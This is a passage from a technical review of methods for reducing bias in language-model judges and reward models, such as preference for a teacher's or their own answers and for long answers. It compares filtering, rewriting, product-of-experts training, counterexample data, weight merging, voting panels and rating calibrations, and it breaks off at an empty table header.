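The second stage can also separate a verdict from the reasons that support it, although the first stage keeps them together. The rewriting prompt asks for a final decision, which can be either answer or a tie, so each record has two possible verdicts: the one that passed the filter and the new decision. The paper doesn't define the training verdict, yₐ, but the subscript matches that of the auxiliary model's text, vₐ, which suggests that yₐ is the new decision.

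Using the new decision would keep the verdict consistent with the reasons but let a weaker judge overrule a verdict that had passed the filter. Using the filtered verdict would leave some records with reasons that support the other answer. A trainer could avoid both problems by keeping only the records where the new decision matches the filtered verdict.

The tie option also complicates the comparison of prompts, because the two simpler prompts don't allow ties. If Liu and colleagues dropped the tied records, the flaws-first student trained on fewer close pairs, and this could explain some of its lead.

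### Removing style from the answers

A trainer can also rewrite the answers that a judge compares. Li and colleagues tried this with off-the-shelf judges in their study of preference leakage. They had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time: style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), format, or wording (such as synonyms and phrase order). Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge. These are the leakage scores for each pair of judges.

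| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style nearly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. Changing the wording reduced it by more than a third, although Li and colleagues call the effect of wording minor. Wording made almost no difference for Llama and Gemini, whose score stayed above 14% whatever the researchers removed. The small changes for GPT-4o and Llama could be due to chance, since scores in the main experiment had a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points across three runs. The researchers never removed all three features together, so the experiment can't show how much leakage comes from content.

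They say the rewriting leaves the content intact, but don't report checking this. Lost content could lower the leakage score without making either judge fairer. Suppose two judges' win rates for the same model differ by 17.5 points, and rewriting removes enough information to turn a fifth of each judge's verdicts into coin flips. The gap would shrink to 14 points, although neither judge's preference had changed. For lost content to explain the whole drop to 9.0%, about half the verdicts would have to become random, which seems unlikely. Still, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias in the same team's test with human labels, which a later section covers.

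### Hiding the author from the judge

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, edited answers to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about passages averaging around 4,200 words and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with those of the others. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

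The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. In these pairs, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63). The first edit replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms chosen by a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B. The results below are for four judges that the researchers added to the original five.

| Judge | Picks the right answer over its own wrong one | After the edit | Recognises its own answers overall | After the edit |
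|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The edit helped every judge, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral-Small improved the most even though it rarely recognised its own answers before or after the edit, so reduced recognition can't fully explain the improvement.

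To check whether the synonyms had made the judge's answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 answers before and after the edit, with five ratings for each, and found no detectable difference in quality. Edits to a judge's own answers also changed its judgments more than edits to other models' answers did. When the researchers included the pairs where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the clearest self-preference.

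A more thorough edit backfired. When judges paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, they recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, a judge relies on which answer it agrees with. Lost content could also have contributed, because a judge that had misunderstood the passage might weaken the correct explanation while paraphrasing it. The human quality check covered only the synonym edit.

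It is easier to check that a rewrite preserves content when the content is code. In a second experiment, another model rewrote the judges' wrong programs in a different coding style, and the researchers discarded the 2% whose outputs changed on the test cases. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct programs over its own wrong ones 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 programs. The judge did not become worse at recognizing its own code. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy stayed the same against three of the six other models.

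It is also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading experiment with three judges, using the control described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B supported its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than the other models' wrong answers, and Llama-3.1-8B supported its own 7.6 points less. Only Llama-4-Scout supported its own more, by 6.5 points.

### What style removal leaves behind

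An answer can reveal which model produced it even without a distinctive style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeatedly choose 20 story constraints from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Although the models wrote no text of their own, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

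Although these choices were recognisable, the models showed no general self-preference. When the same ten models scored the selections without labels, they seemed to prefer their own, but this preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The researchers also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges but allowed the effect to differ between them.

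Labels saying who made a selection had a clearer effect. Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said it was their own than when the prompt said it was another language model's, regardless of who had actually made it. Trainers should remove any statement of who wrote an answer, including a chatbot's mention of its own name, before trying more elaborate rewriting.

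Rewriting the teacher's answers can help a student judge only by removing features that the student favours. One of these is extra detail, which a rewriter must keep if it is to preserve content. In the essay case, changing the style would leave the pros and cons in place. Deleting them would create a different answer, and the original verdict might no longer apply.

If only the training data were rewritten, the judge would also not be trained on GPT-4's usual style but would still be given answers in that style in use, and Mistral's initial preference for GPT-4's bad answers could remain. Users would then have to rewrite each answer before judging it, which adds a generation step and another chance to lose content.

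## Training against a bias that has been isolated

Filtering and rewriting both rely on an auxiliary model that doesn't share the teacher's preference. The reverse approach deliberately uses a second model that does. The trainer builds this bias-only model from features that shouldn't decide a verdict, such as style or length, then trains the main model on what those features leave unexplained. The trainer doesn't have to find a fair second judge, but usually has to know what the bias looks like.

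### Two ways to use a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe two ways to do this. The first is a product of experts. Split an input x into the part that carries the bias, x_b, and everything else, x_r. If the two parts are independent once the label y is known, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_r) × P(x_b | y) ∝ P(y | x_r) × P(y | x_b) / P(y)

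A judge's training set usually contains each pair in both orders, so the two verdicts are equally common and P(y) drops out. The main model's probability p then stands in for the first factor and the bias-only model's probability b for the second:

combined(y) = p(y) b(y) / ( p(0) b(0) + p(1) b(1) )

This is the same as adding the two log-probabilities and rescaling. The trainer minimises −log combined(y), updates only the main model, and discards the bias-only model afterwards. Since b already accounts for the style, the loss falls little if the main model learns it too.

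The second way keeps the ordinary loss but weights each record by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the auxiliary model's probability for the recorded verdict y. Suppose a style-only model gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.9. A verdict for that answer gets a weight of 0.1, and a verdict against it gets 0.9. The product of experts starts with the same ratio if the main model is undecided. The combined probability of the teacher's answer is then 0.9, so the update is proportional to 0.1 for a verdict in its favor and 0.9 for a verdict against it.

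With only two possible verdicts, both methods also have the same ideal solution, which divides the odds in the training labels by the bias-only model's odds. At b = 0.9, the main model learns to favour the teacher's answer only where the full input makes that verdict more than 90% likely. At 85%, the odds fall from 5.7 to 0.63, so the main model picks the other answer.

This overcorrects when the teacher's answers really are better. Suppose the teacher preferred its own answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs and was correct in 800 of those, and that its other 100 verdicts were all correct. After weighting, each group of verdicts counts as 90. The 800 correct verdicts for the teacher's answer now count as only 80, and one in nine of the verdicts for its answer is still wrong. The weights make the teacher's win rate 50%, when it should be 80%. They would give the right rate only if the teacher's answers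 were better half the time, as in the earlier example with 675 verdicts for the teacher.

A trainer who knew how often the teacher's answer is actually better could remove only the excess preference for it. The teacher's answer wins at odds of 9 to 1 in the labels but should win at 4 to 1, so the excess is 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. Weighting verdicts for the teacher by 0.31 and verdicts against it by 0.69 gives the teacher 80% of the weighted total, which is the true rate. But finding the true rate requires ground truth for at least a sample.

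The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because the teacher's style and the substance of its answers come from the same model. Clark and colleagues built an artificial three-way task in which a second clue indicated when the biased feature was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. Used alone, the main model gave the option suggested by the bias a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

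Neither method corrects the written reasons. A product of experts applied only to the verdict leaves the student copying them as before.

### The cost on ordinary test data

Clark and colleagues tested their methods on several tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, often predict yes when the sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs for which that prediction is wrong, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The bias-only model was a simple classifier whose only inputs were measures of word overlap.

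Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, repeated the product of experts and added their own method, confidence regularisation. Both teams used BERT as the main model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Study | Method | HANS | Ordinary MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | +5.5 | −1.3 |
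| Clark and colleagues | Weights of 1 − b | +6.8 | −0.7 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | +8.1 | −1.6 |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularisation | +8.0 | +0.1 |

Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop in ordinary accuracy under product of experts to examples that word overlap could already solve. These examples contributed little to the main model's training. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the failures on HANS.

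Their alternative keeps every example and lowers the confidence of its target. They first train a copy of the main model in the usual way. If p(j) is the probability this copy gives to label j, and β is the bias-only model's probability for the recorded label, the new target is

target(j) = p(j)^(1 − β) / Σₖ p(k)^(1 − β)

In the style example, suppose the first copy assigns 95% probability to each recorded verdict. A verdict for the teacher's answer has β = 0.9, and its target falls to 0.57. A verdict against it has β = 0.1 and a target of 0.93. The target for a verdict in the teacher's favor therefore still favors the teacher's answer, whether or not the verdict was sound.

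All these methods work poorly when most of the data fit the bias. In a duplicate-question dataset, word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. The product of experts raised accuracy on adversarial non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on ordinary duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8%. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the adversarial non-duplicates to only 19.8%, but lowered it on ordinary duplicates only to 85.0%. A strong teacher that usually prefers its own answers would produce similarly lopsided data.

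Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, avoided having to name the bias. They trained two image classifiers side by side and made the first one biased by emphasising examples it already found easy. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the recorded label and q lies between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each update by p^q, which is smallest for hard examples. The second classifier gives each example a weight of

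w = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and main classifiers. If the main classifier gives a label 0.6, the weight is 0.17 when the biased classifier gives that label 0.9, and 0.82 when it gives it 0.1.

In one test, colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images. The method raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated. That test set can't show whether accuracy fell on ordinary data. The method also assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the task, which is plausible for a preference for long, polished answers. But random labelling errors are hard to learn too, so the method could give mistaken verdicts some of the highest weights.

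### Length bias in reward models

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to reward models that favour long answers. They paired a main model of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only model of 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, so that it would learn little except length. They trained both models together, then used only the main one to supply the reward.

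The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. Accuracy with BLOOMZ rose from 66.9% to 67.5%. But the bias-only model's accuracy also rose with model size, from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and was always within a point of the main model's. A pure length rule would score about the same at every size, so the larger bias-only models had probably learned something about quality too. The main model could then lose useful information along with the bias.

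Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, made sure that their second model could learn only length, because an answer's length was its only input. It learns to predict the reward model's scores, including any curve in the relationship. The reward model then trains on

loss = preference loss + | ρ(r, r̂) |

where r is its own score, r̂ is the score predicted from length, and ρ is their correlation. The two models take turns, training for eight steps at a time.

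The corrected model became less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and more accurate on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The first group made up 58% of the test set, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues describe the drop as the loss of a shortcut, and some of it surely is. But if longer answers are better on average in this data, an accurate reward should correlate with length, and forcing that correlation towards zero penalises good long answers. *CoLD* (2025) applies the same concern to models that score steps in mathematical reasoning, and includes Shen and colleagues' product of experts among the methods it compares.

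*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove bias without requiring a measured feature such as length. The method assumes that hidden factors generate the text and that only some of them reflect real preferences. Under the paper's assumptions, a trainer can recover the relevant factors even without a proxy for the spurious ones. How much this helps against a teacher's preference depends on whether those assumptions hold for model-written answers.

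### Constructed counterexamples

A trainer can also add pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature. This requires no bias-only model, and it trains the main model directly not to favor the feature.

In *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a Vicuna-7B judge not to favor answers that read well but answer the wrong question. They used data from JudgeLM, whose verdicts came from GPT-4. For each question, they found a similar but different one and used its preferred answer as a bad answer to the first. On LLMBar, the judge's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 65.7% on one adversarial part and from 23.9% to 72.8% on another, but fell from 71.5% to 69.0% on ordinary pairs.

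Accuracy fell from 48.9% to 39.4% on the part where GPT-4 wrote the bad answers. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing teacher preference, since GPT-4 had also supplied the judge's training verdicts. The part has only 47 pairs, so the drop amounts to four or five more mistakes and could be chance, but it gives no evidence of improvement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their retrieved answers did not reproduce GPT-4's distinctive style.

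They also trained a classifier to recognise superficially attractive answers without seeing the question, and used it to choose harder counterexamples. The judge's average score fell from 54.8% to 47.1% with the classifier alone, and to 54.1% when they combined it with a similarity measure. A style-only model may therefore be harder to build than the worked example suggests, because whether detail is attractive can depend on the question.

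Liu and colleagues used *OffsetBias* as a test, but Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) created it as training data of this kind. They built 8,504 pairs, each with a good and a bad answer, and made the bad answers in two ways. For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 changed the question slightly and answered the new version. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The good answers came from GPT-3.5 or existing datasets. They dropped pairs that two weaker judges both got right, since these were too easy.

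They then trained Llama-3-8B on 268,000 human preferences, with and without the new pairs. Adding the pairs raised the model's score from 66.3% to 85.0% on their own bias test, and from 73.7% to 77.9% on human preferences from MT-Bench.

GPT-4 wrote 88% of the bad answers, so a judge could do well on this training data just by rejecting GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues suggest that learning to reject GPT-4's qualities may explain some of the improvement. They also warn that the dataset adds a bias in the opposite direction and recommend using it only as a supplement. Yet accuracy on the LLMBar pairs with bad answers from GPT-4 rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, so the judge may mostly have learned to spot planted faults.

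### Bias-aware training in 2026

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 biases, including those toward length, confident tone, flattery and invented citations. For biases related to an answer's text, GPT-4o writes extra bad answers that contain subtle errors and have the feature being targeted. For others, such as claims about what most people prefer, the researchers change the prompt. GPT-4o then checks that the original preferred answer is still better, which removes 11.9% of the new pairs.

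A judge that writes reasons first learns from 100 GPT-4o explanations for each bias. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. A judge that only gives scores instead learns to rank the good answer above all the bad ones at once:

loss = − log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the original good and bad answers, s̃ᵢ is the score of an added bad answer, and τ controls how much weight the bad answers scoring closest to the good one get.

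The main measure is bias sensitivity, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the researchers insert a bias. The results below are percentages for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. "Original pairs" and "biased pairs" show accuracy before and after the insertion.

| Judge | Training data | Bias sensitivity | Original pairs | Biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons | No added counterexamples | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
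| Writes reasons | OffsetBias | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Writes reasons | Bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Gives scores | No added counterexamples | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Gives scores | OffsetBias | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| Gives scores | Bias-aware, new loss | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

Much of the improvement in the scoring judge comes from the data. Training on the bias-aware data with the same older loss as the OffsetBias version reduced sensitivity to 14.4%. But the comparison favours the bias-aware data because it covers the same 12 biases as the test, while OffsetBias targets general kinds of error.

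The last two columns suggest that the training overcorrected. Inserting an irrelevant feature should leave a fair judge's accuracy about the same, but both bias-aware judges were about 5 points more accurate after the insertion. In all the tests except those for gender and race, the inserted feature favours the worse answer, so a judge can gain accuracy by treating the feature as a bad sign. Bias sensitivity doesn't measure this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Putting the same features in the better answers would be a simple way to check for overcorrection.

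None of the 12 biases is a preference for the teacher's answers or the judge's own. GPT-4o wrote the added bad answers, so these judges too could learn to reject GPT-4o's style. The judge that writes reasons is also first trained to copy GPT-4o's explanations. Training it first on verdicts alone gave a sensitivity of 14.3%, compared with 10.8% with the explanations. The explanations help on this measure, but they could also pass GPT-4o's preferences to the judge.

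### What the trainer needs to know

Two methods from 2026 reduce the need for a list of biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of what a reward model responds to, discards those related to real quality, and inserts the features described in the rest into losing answers for further training. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases. A large model adds them to bad answers, then looks for further biases in the judge's explanations of its mistakes. The method keeps a proposed bias if inserting it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test. It found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, and DPO on pairs built from them reduced the judges' bias. Because any rise in the error rate is enough for a bias to be kept, some of these biases may be noise.

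| Method | What the trainer must know or supply | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, 1 − b weights, confidence regularisation | Which features carry the bias | A biased one |
| Learning from Failure | That the bias is easier to learn than the task | A biased one |
| Length fitting | That length is the problem | One that sees only length |
| Retrieved wrong answers | Preferred answers to similar questions | None to judge or write answers |
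| OffsetBias | What kinds of error to plant | Models to write and check bad answers |
| Bias-aware training | A list of biases | A model to write and check bad answers |
| *RewardExplainer*, *BIASSCOPE* | How to tell a bias from real quality | A model to find and insert biases |

The methods in the first four rows don't need an unbiased second judge. Methods that generate counterexamples can use a biased writer, but they need a reliable check that the bad answer is still worse. If GPT-4 checked counterexamples written in its own style, it might throw out the ones it wrongly preferred, which are the ones a student judge most needs.

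None of these studies tested whether its method stops a judge from favouring its teacher's answers. A direct test could use a bias-only model whose only input is which model wrote each answer. The test would need pairs that compare the teacher's answers with other models' answers, which the Preference Collection lacks. If the source of each answer is unknown, a style classifier like the one in the preference leakage study might substitute for that information. The trainer would also need human verdicts on a sample of pairs to estimate how many of the teacher's wins were deserved. Without them, the bias-only model would count all of the teacher's advantage as bias.

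## Corrections made after training

A trainer can also keep the teacher's data unchanged and correct the judge after training. Developers who use a closed model as a judge often have no other option, because they can't retrain it. The auxiliary model can contribute its weights, a vote, a critique of the judge's verdict, or a reference point for adjusting the judge's scores.

### Averaging two judges' weights

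Weight merging needs two copies of the same base model. The trainer fine-tunes one on the teacher's records and the other on the auxiliary model's records, then averages every parameter:

θ_merged = α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_auxiliary

Liu and colleagues merged two Mistral judges with α = 0.5 as a baseline for AGDe-Judge. The merged model is the same size as each original judge, so it takes no more compute to run.

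A linear approximation shows what averaging does to a preference. Let b be the extra log-odds that a judge gives to the teacher's answer over an equally good answer from another model. If training moved both copies only a little from their shared starting point, then

b_merged ≈ α b_teacher + (1 − α) b_auxiliary

Suppose b is 1.2 for the judge trained on the teacher's data and 0.4 for the other. With α = 0.5, the merged judge has b = 0.8, so it picks the teacher's answer over an equally good one 69% of the time instead of 77%. The merged judge would reach 50% only if the other judge had an equally strong preference against the teacher. Lowering α weakens the preference more, but it also weakens whatever the teacher taught well. Both copies keep any preference the base model already had, so averaging doesn't weaken it. This limit applies to Mistral, which favoured GPT-4's bad answers even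 before it was trained as a judge.

The approximation is rough. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the auxiliary model, the merged judge scored 0.293 on OffsetBias, better than either parent model (0.182 and 0.269) but below untrained Mistral (0.322).

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues merged judges for a different purpose, to combine one that scores single answers with one that compares pairs. With Mistral as the base model, the merged judge averaged 73.5% on pairwise tests, against 72.6% for the pairwise judge alone. Merging two pairwise judges that differed only in their random seeds gave an average of 72.2%. Merging therefore seems to help only when the two judges have learned different things. Judges taught by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in their teacher but not in their format, a combination that Kim and colleagues didn't test. Both judges merged in *Prometheus 2* had learned from GPT-4's text,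 so merging them was unlikely to dilute a preference for GPT-4.

The best α also depended on the task. Kim and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 on the scoring judge worked best for scoring and 0.3 for comparing pairs. A trainer can try many values without retraining, and a small set of human verdicts would be enough to choose a rough value.

### Panels and the weight of each vote

A panel keeps the judges separate and combines their verdicts. Kuai and colleagues compared majority voting with two weighted schemes, using the three judges from their audit of shared failures. In the full scheme each judge's weight is proportional to

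q^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

where q is the judge's competence on a set of questions with known answers. R is its average dependence on the other judges, and T is its dependence on the model whose answer it is marking. Both combine the two dependence measures described earlier. The researchers fitted κ, η₁ and η₂ on 500 questions and tested the panel on 500 others.

| Voting scheme | Accuracy | Precision |
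|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| Weighted by competence | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| Weighted by competence and dependence | 0.882 | 0.896 |

Competence accounts for 3.4 of the 3.5 percentage points gained in accuracy. Dependence did a little more for precision, adding half a point.

Accounting for dependence between judges can help a panel of three only a little. If the panel accepts an answer when more than half the total weight supports it, weighting can beat majority voting only by giving one judge more than half the weight, so that it decides alone. If every weight is below one half, any two judges outvote the third, as in majority voting. Kuai and colleagues don't report the strongest judge's accuracy on its own, and that judge may have done as well as the panel at a fraction of the cost.

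Suppose three judges have competences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, with κ = 8. The best judge gets a weight of 0.62, so it decides every case. If that weight is halved because the judge depends on the model being graded, it becomes 0.45 after rescaling, and the majority decides again. Dependence changes a verdict only when it moves a weight across one half. A larger panel would be a better test.

T is the useful term for a judge with teacher preference bias, because it can reduce the weight of the judge's vote on answers from the teacher. This works only if the dependence measures detect the connection between the judge and the teacher, and they miss any habit that most models share.

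### Critiques of a verdict

A second model can also criticise a verdict so that the judge can reconsider it. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a Reasoning-based Bias Detector to do this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. The detector reads the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and judges again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

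The training labels come from pairs of test items, each with an original and an altered version. The label is "biased" if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. For length bias, the original has a correct maths answer with its working and a wrong answer of similar length. The altered version cuts the correct answer to its final number, about 2 tokens against 139. The other three biases concern the order of the answers, a false claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong one, and emotional tone. A larger reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept the explanations that reached the right label, about 1,670 in total.

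Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Most of that gain came from length bias, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points, compared with 9.9 for the false majority and 8.5 for tone. For answer order, the researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy, and it rose by 7.2 points.

The gain on length may be partly an overcorrection. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the altered items rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it was right on both versions of an item only 44.0% of the time. On another 48% of items, it got the original wrong and the altered version right, even though the correct answer had lost its working. Removing the working shouldn't help a fair judge. The detector may have learned that the short answer is right, which is always true in this test, or it may have solved the problem itself. Giving GPT-4o only the detector's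 yes-or-no label raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, while the full analysis raised it to 91.2%, so the content of the analysis matters.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested the detector in October 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. They added three biases missing from its training: invented citations, confident phrasing and polished formatting. The detector reduced accuracy in five of the nine pairings of a judge with a new bias. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, although its training had covered this bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

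Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict improved on ordinary prompting in 20 of 21 combinations and required no second model. For invented citations, the critique usually helped less than a warning given before the verdict. Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes after the critique and 62 with the warning. It often noticed that a citation was fake but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. All three new tests put the attractive feature in the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusts citations or formatting in general scores better on them.

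Neither study covers teacher preference. Training a detector for it would require two versions of each item, with and without the teacher's style, and a check that the same answer is still better. Self-critique needs no such data, but a judge can't easily correct for a style it doesn't recognise.

### Pulling judges towards agreement

Leaderboards often turn pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. When model i meets model j, its rating changes by

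R_i ← R_i + K (r − σ(R_i − R_j))

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the update. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjust this rule separately for each comparison. A small neural network chooses K and replaces r with a value between 0 and 1.

The network's inputs come from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network can give that win less weight. Training uses no human labels, and its target is the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings. The loss increases as each judge's ratings move away from that average.

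Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another, producing 450,000 verdicts for training. Zhang and colleagues then applied the network without retraining to 100 new prompts with human preferences. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of a model's rating across judges, averaged over the ten models.

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
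| Ordinary Elo, average judge | 193.95 | 0.651 |
| UDA, average judge | 70.97 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer, average judge | 65.64 | 0.510 |
| Plain average of the ten judges' Elo ratings | – | 0.89 |

The third row shows whether judges that agree more are also more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human judgments fell below its starting value. The correlations are rough because they compare only ten models, but a smaller spread between judges isn't evidence of a smaller bias.

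The theory in the paper has the same limit. It models UDA as moving each judge's error part of the way towards the average error, and proves that the total size of the errors can't rise. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 60, 60 and 0 points. Moving each error halfway to the average of 40 leaves errors of 50, 50 and 20. The spread has halved, but the average error is still 40, and the judge that had been accurate now overrates the model. Errors in opposite directions do shrink under this rule, so the method suits biases that differ between judges. If most of the judges had learned from GPT-4, UDA would pull a fair judge towards their shared preference, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

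The plain average also did better than UDA, so averaging the ratings is the better choice for someone who already has verdicts from all ten judges. UDA is more useful for someone who can pay for several judges once, to train the network, and then wants to run only one.

### A correction for the judge's own family

Another option is to estimate a judge's favouritism as a number and subtract it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, do this with an extended Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate ability from wins and losses:

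P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

Here θ is a model's ability, γ is the effect of answer order, and λ is the bonus the judge gives to certain models, in this case those from its own family. A version of this model with an added term for length, fitted to GPT-4's verdicts and scores on MT-Bench, gave a same-family bonus of 0.411 in log-odds. That would give a GPT model a 60% chance of beating an equally good model from another company. For comparison, one standard deviation of extra length added 0.163.

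The paper reports no confidence interval for the bonus for GPT models, and the bonus is hard to distinguish from ability. If GPT-4 is the only judge, adding 0.1 to the bonus and subtracting 0.1 from the ability of every GPT model leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the estimate depends on the penalty that the fitting method places on large parameters. The paper describes the judge as GPT-4, but it also reports that judges vary in their response to answer order, which suggests that some verdicts came from other judges.

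Removing a bonus should lower the ratings of the models that received it, yet Katoch and colleagues report the largest upward corrections for models from the judge's own provider. The other terms may have outweighed the bonus, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

Human verdicts on the same pairs would solve the first problem, because with the human bonus fixed at zero, λ would measure how far the judge departs from people. The same term could describe a student judge's preference for its teacher's answers. Since λ is a single number, it can be used to correct a ranking but not to identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

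### Five corrections tested on the same pairs

Li and colleagues compared several corrections on the human-labelled pairs that had shown that GPT-4 favours related models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Error bias is the gap, in percentage points, between GPT-4's rates of wrongly choosing and wrongly rejecting the related model's answer.

| Correction | What it changes | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 |
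| Prompting | Warns the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Asks for reasons before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | Shifts every verdict by one estimated bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | Shifts each verdict by the bias estimated on similar cases | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made a large difference. Li and colleagues give no sample size or confidence intervals. If each group had 200 pairs, the standard error would be about 4 points, enough to account for the differences between the other rows. The warning's failure is consistent with their finding that judges can't recognise answers from related models.

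Both calibrations estimate the bias on a held-out set, so it is surprising that the automatic version didn't help. It uses the judge's log-probabilities for choosing each side, and it may treat any departure from an even split as bias. If the related model should win 30% of the time and the judge picks it 40% of the time, shifting the average to 50% would increase the bias. Vicuna and Alpaca are weak models, so this could have happened here. Contextual calibration would avoid the problem if it compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

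Error bias can also fall because the judge makes more mistakes in the other direction. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy after each correction, so the judge may have become less accurate as its error bias dropped to 7.3.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on access to the judge's weights, the budget for each judgment and the supply of labels.

| Correction | Works with a closed judge | Extra work per judgment | Labels needed |
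|---|---|---|---|
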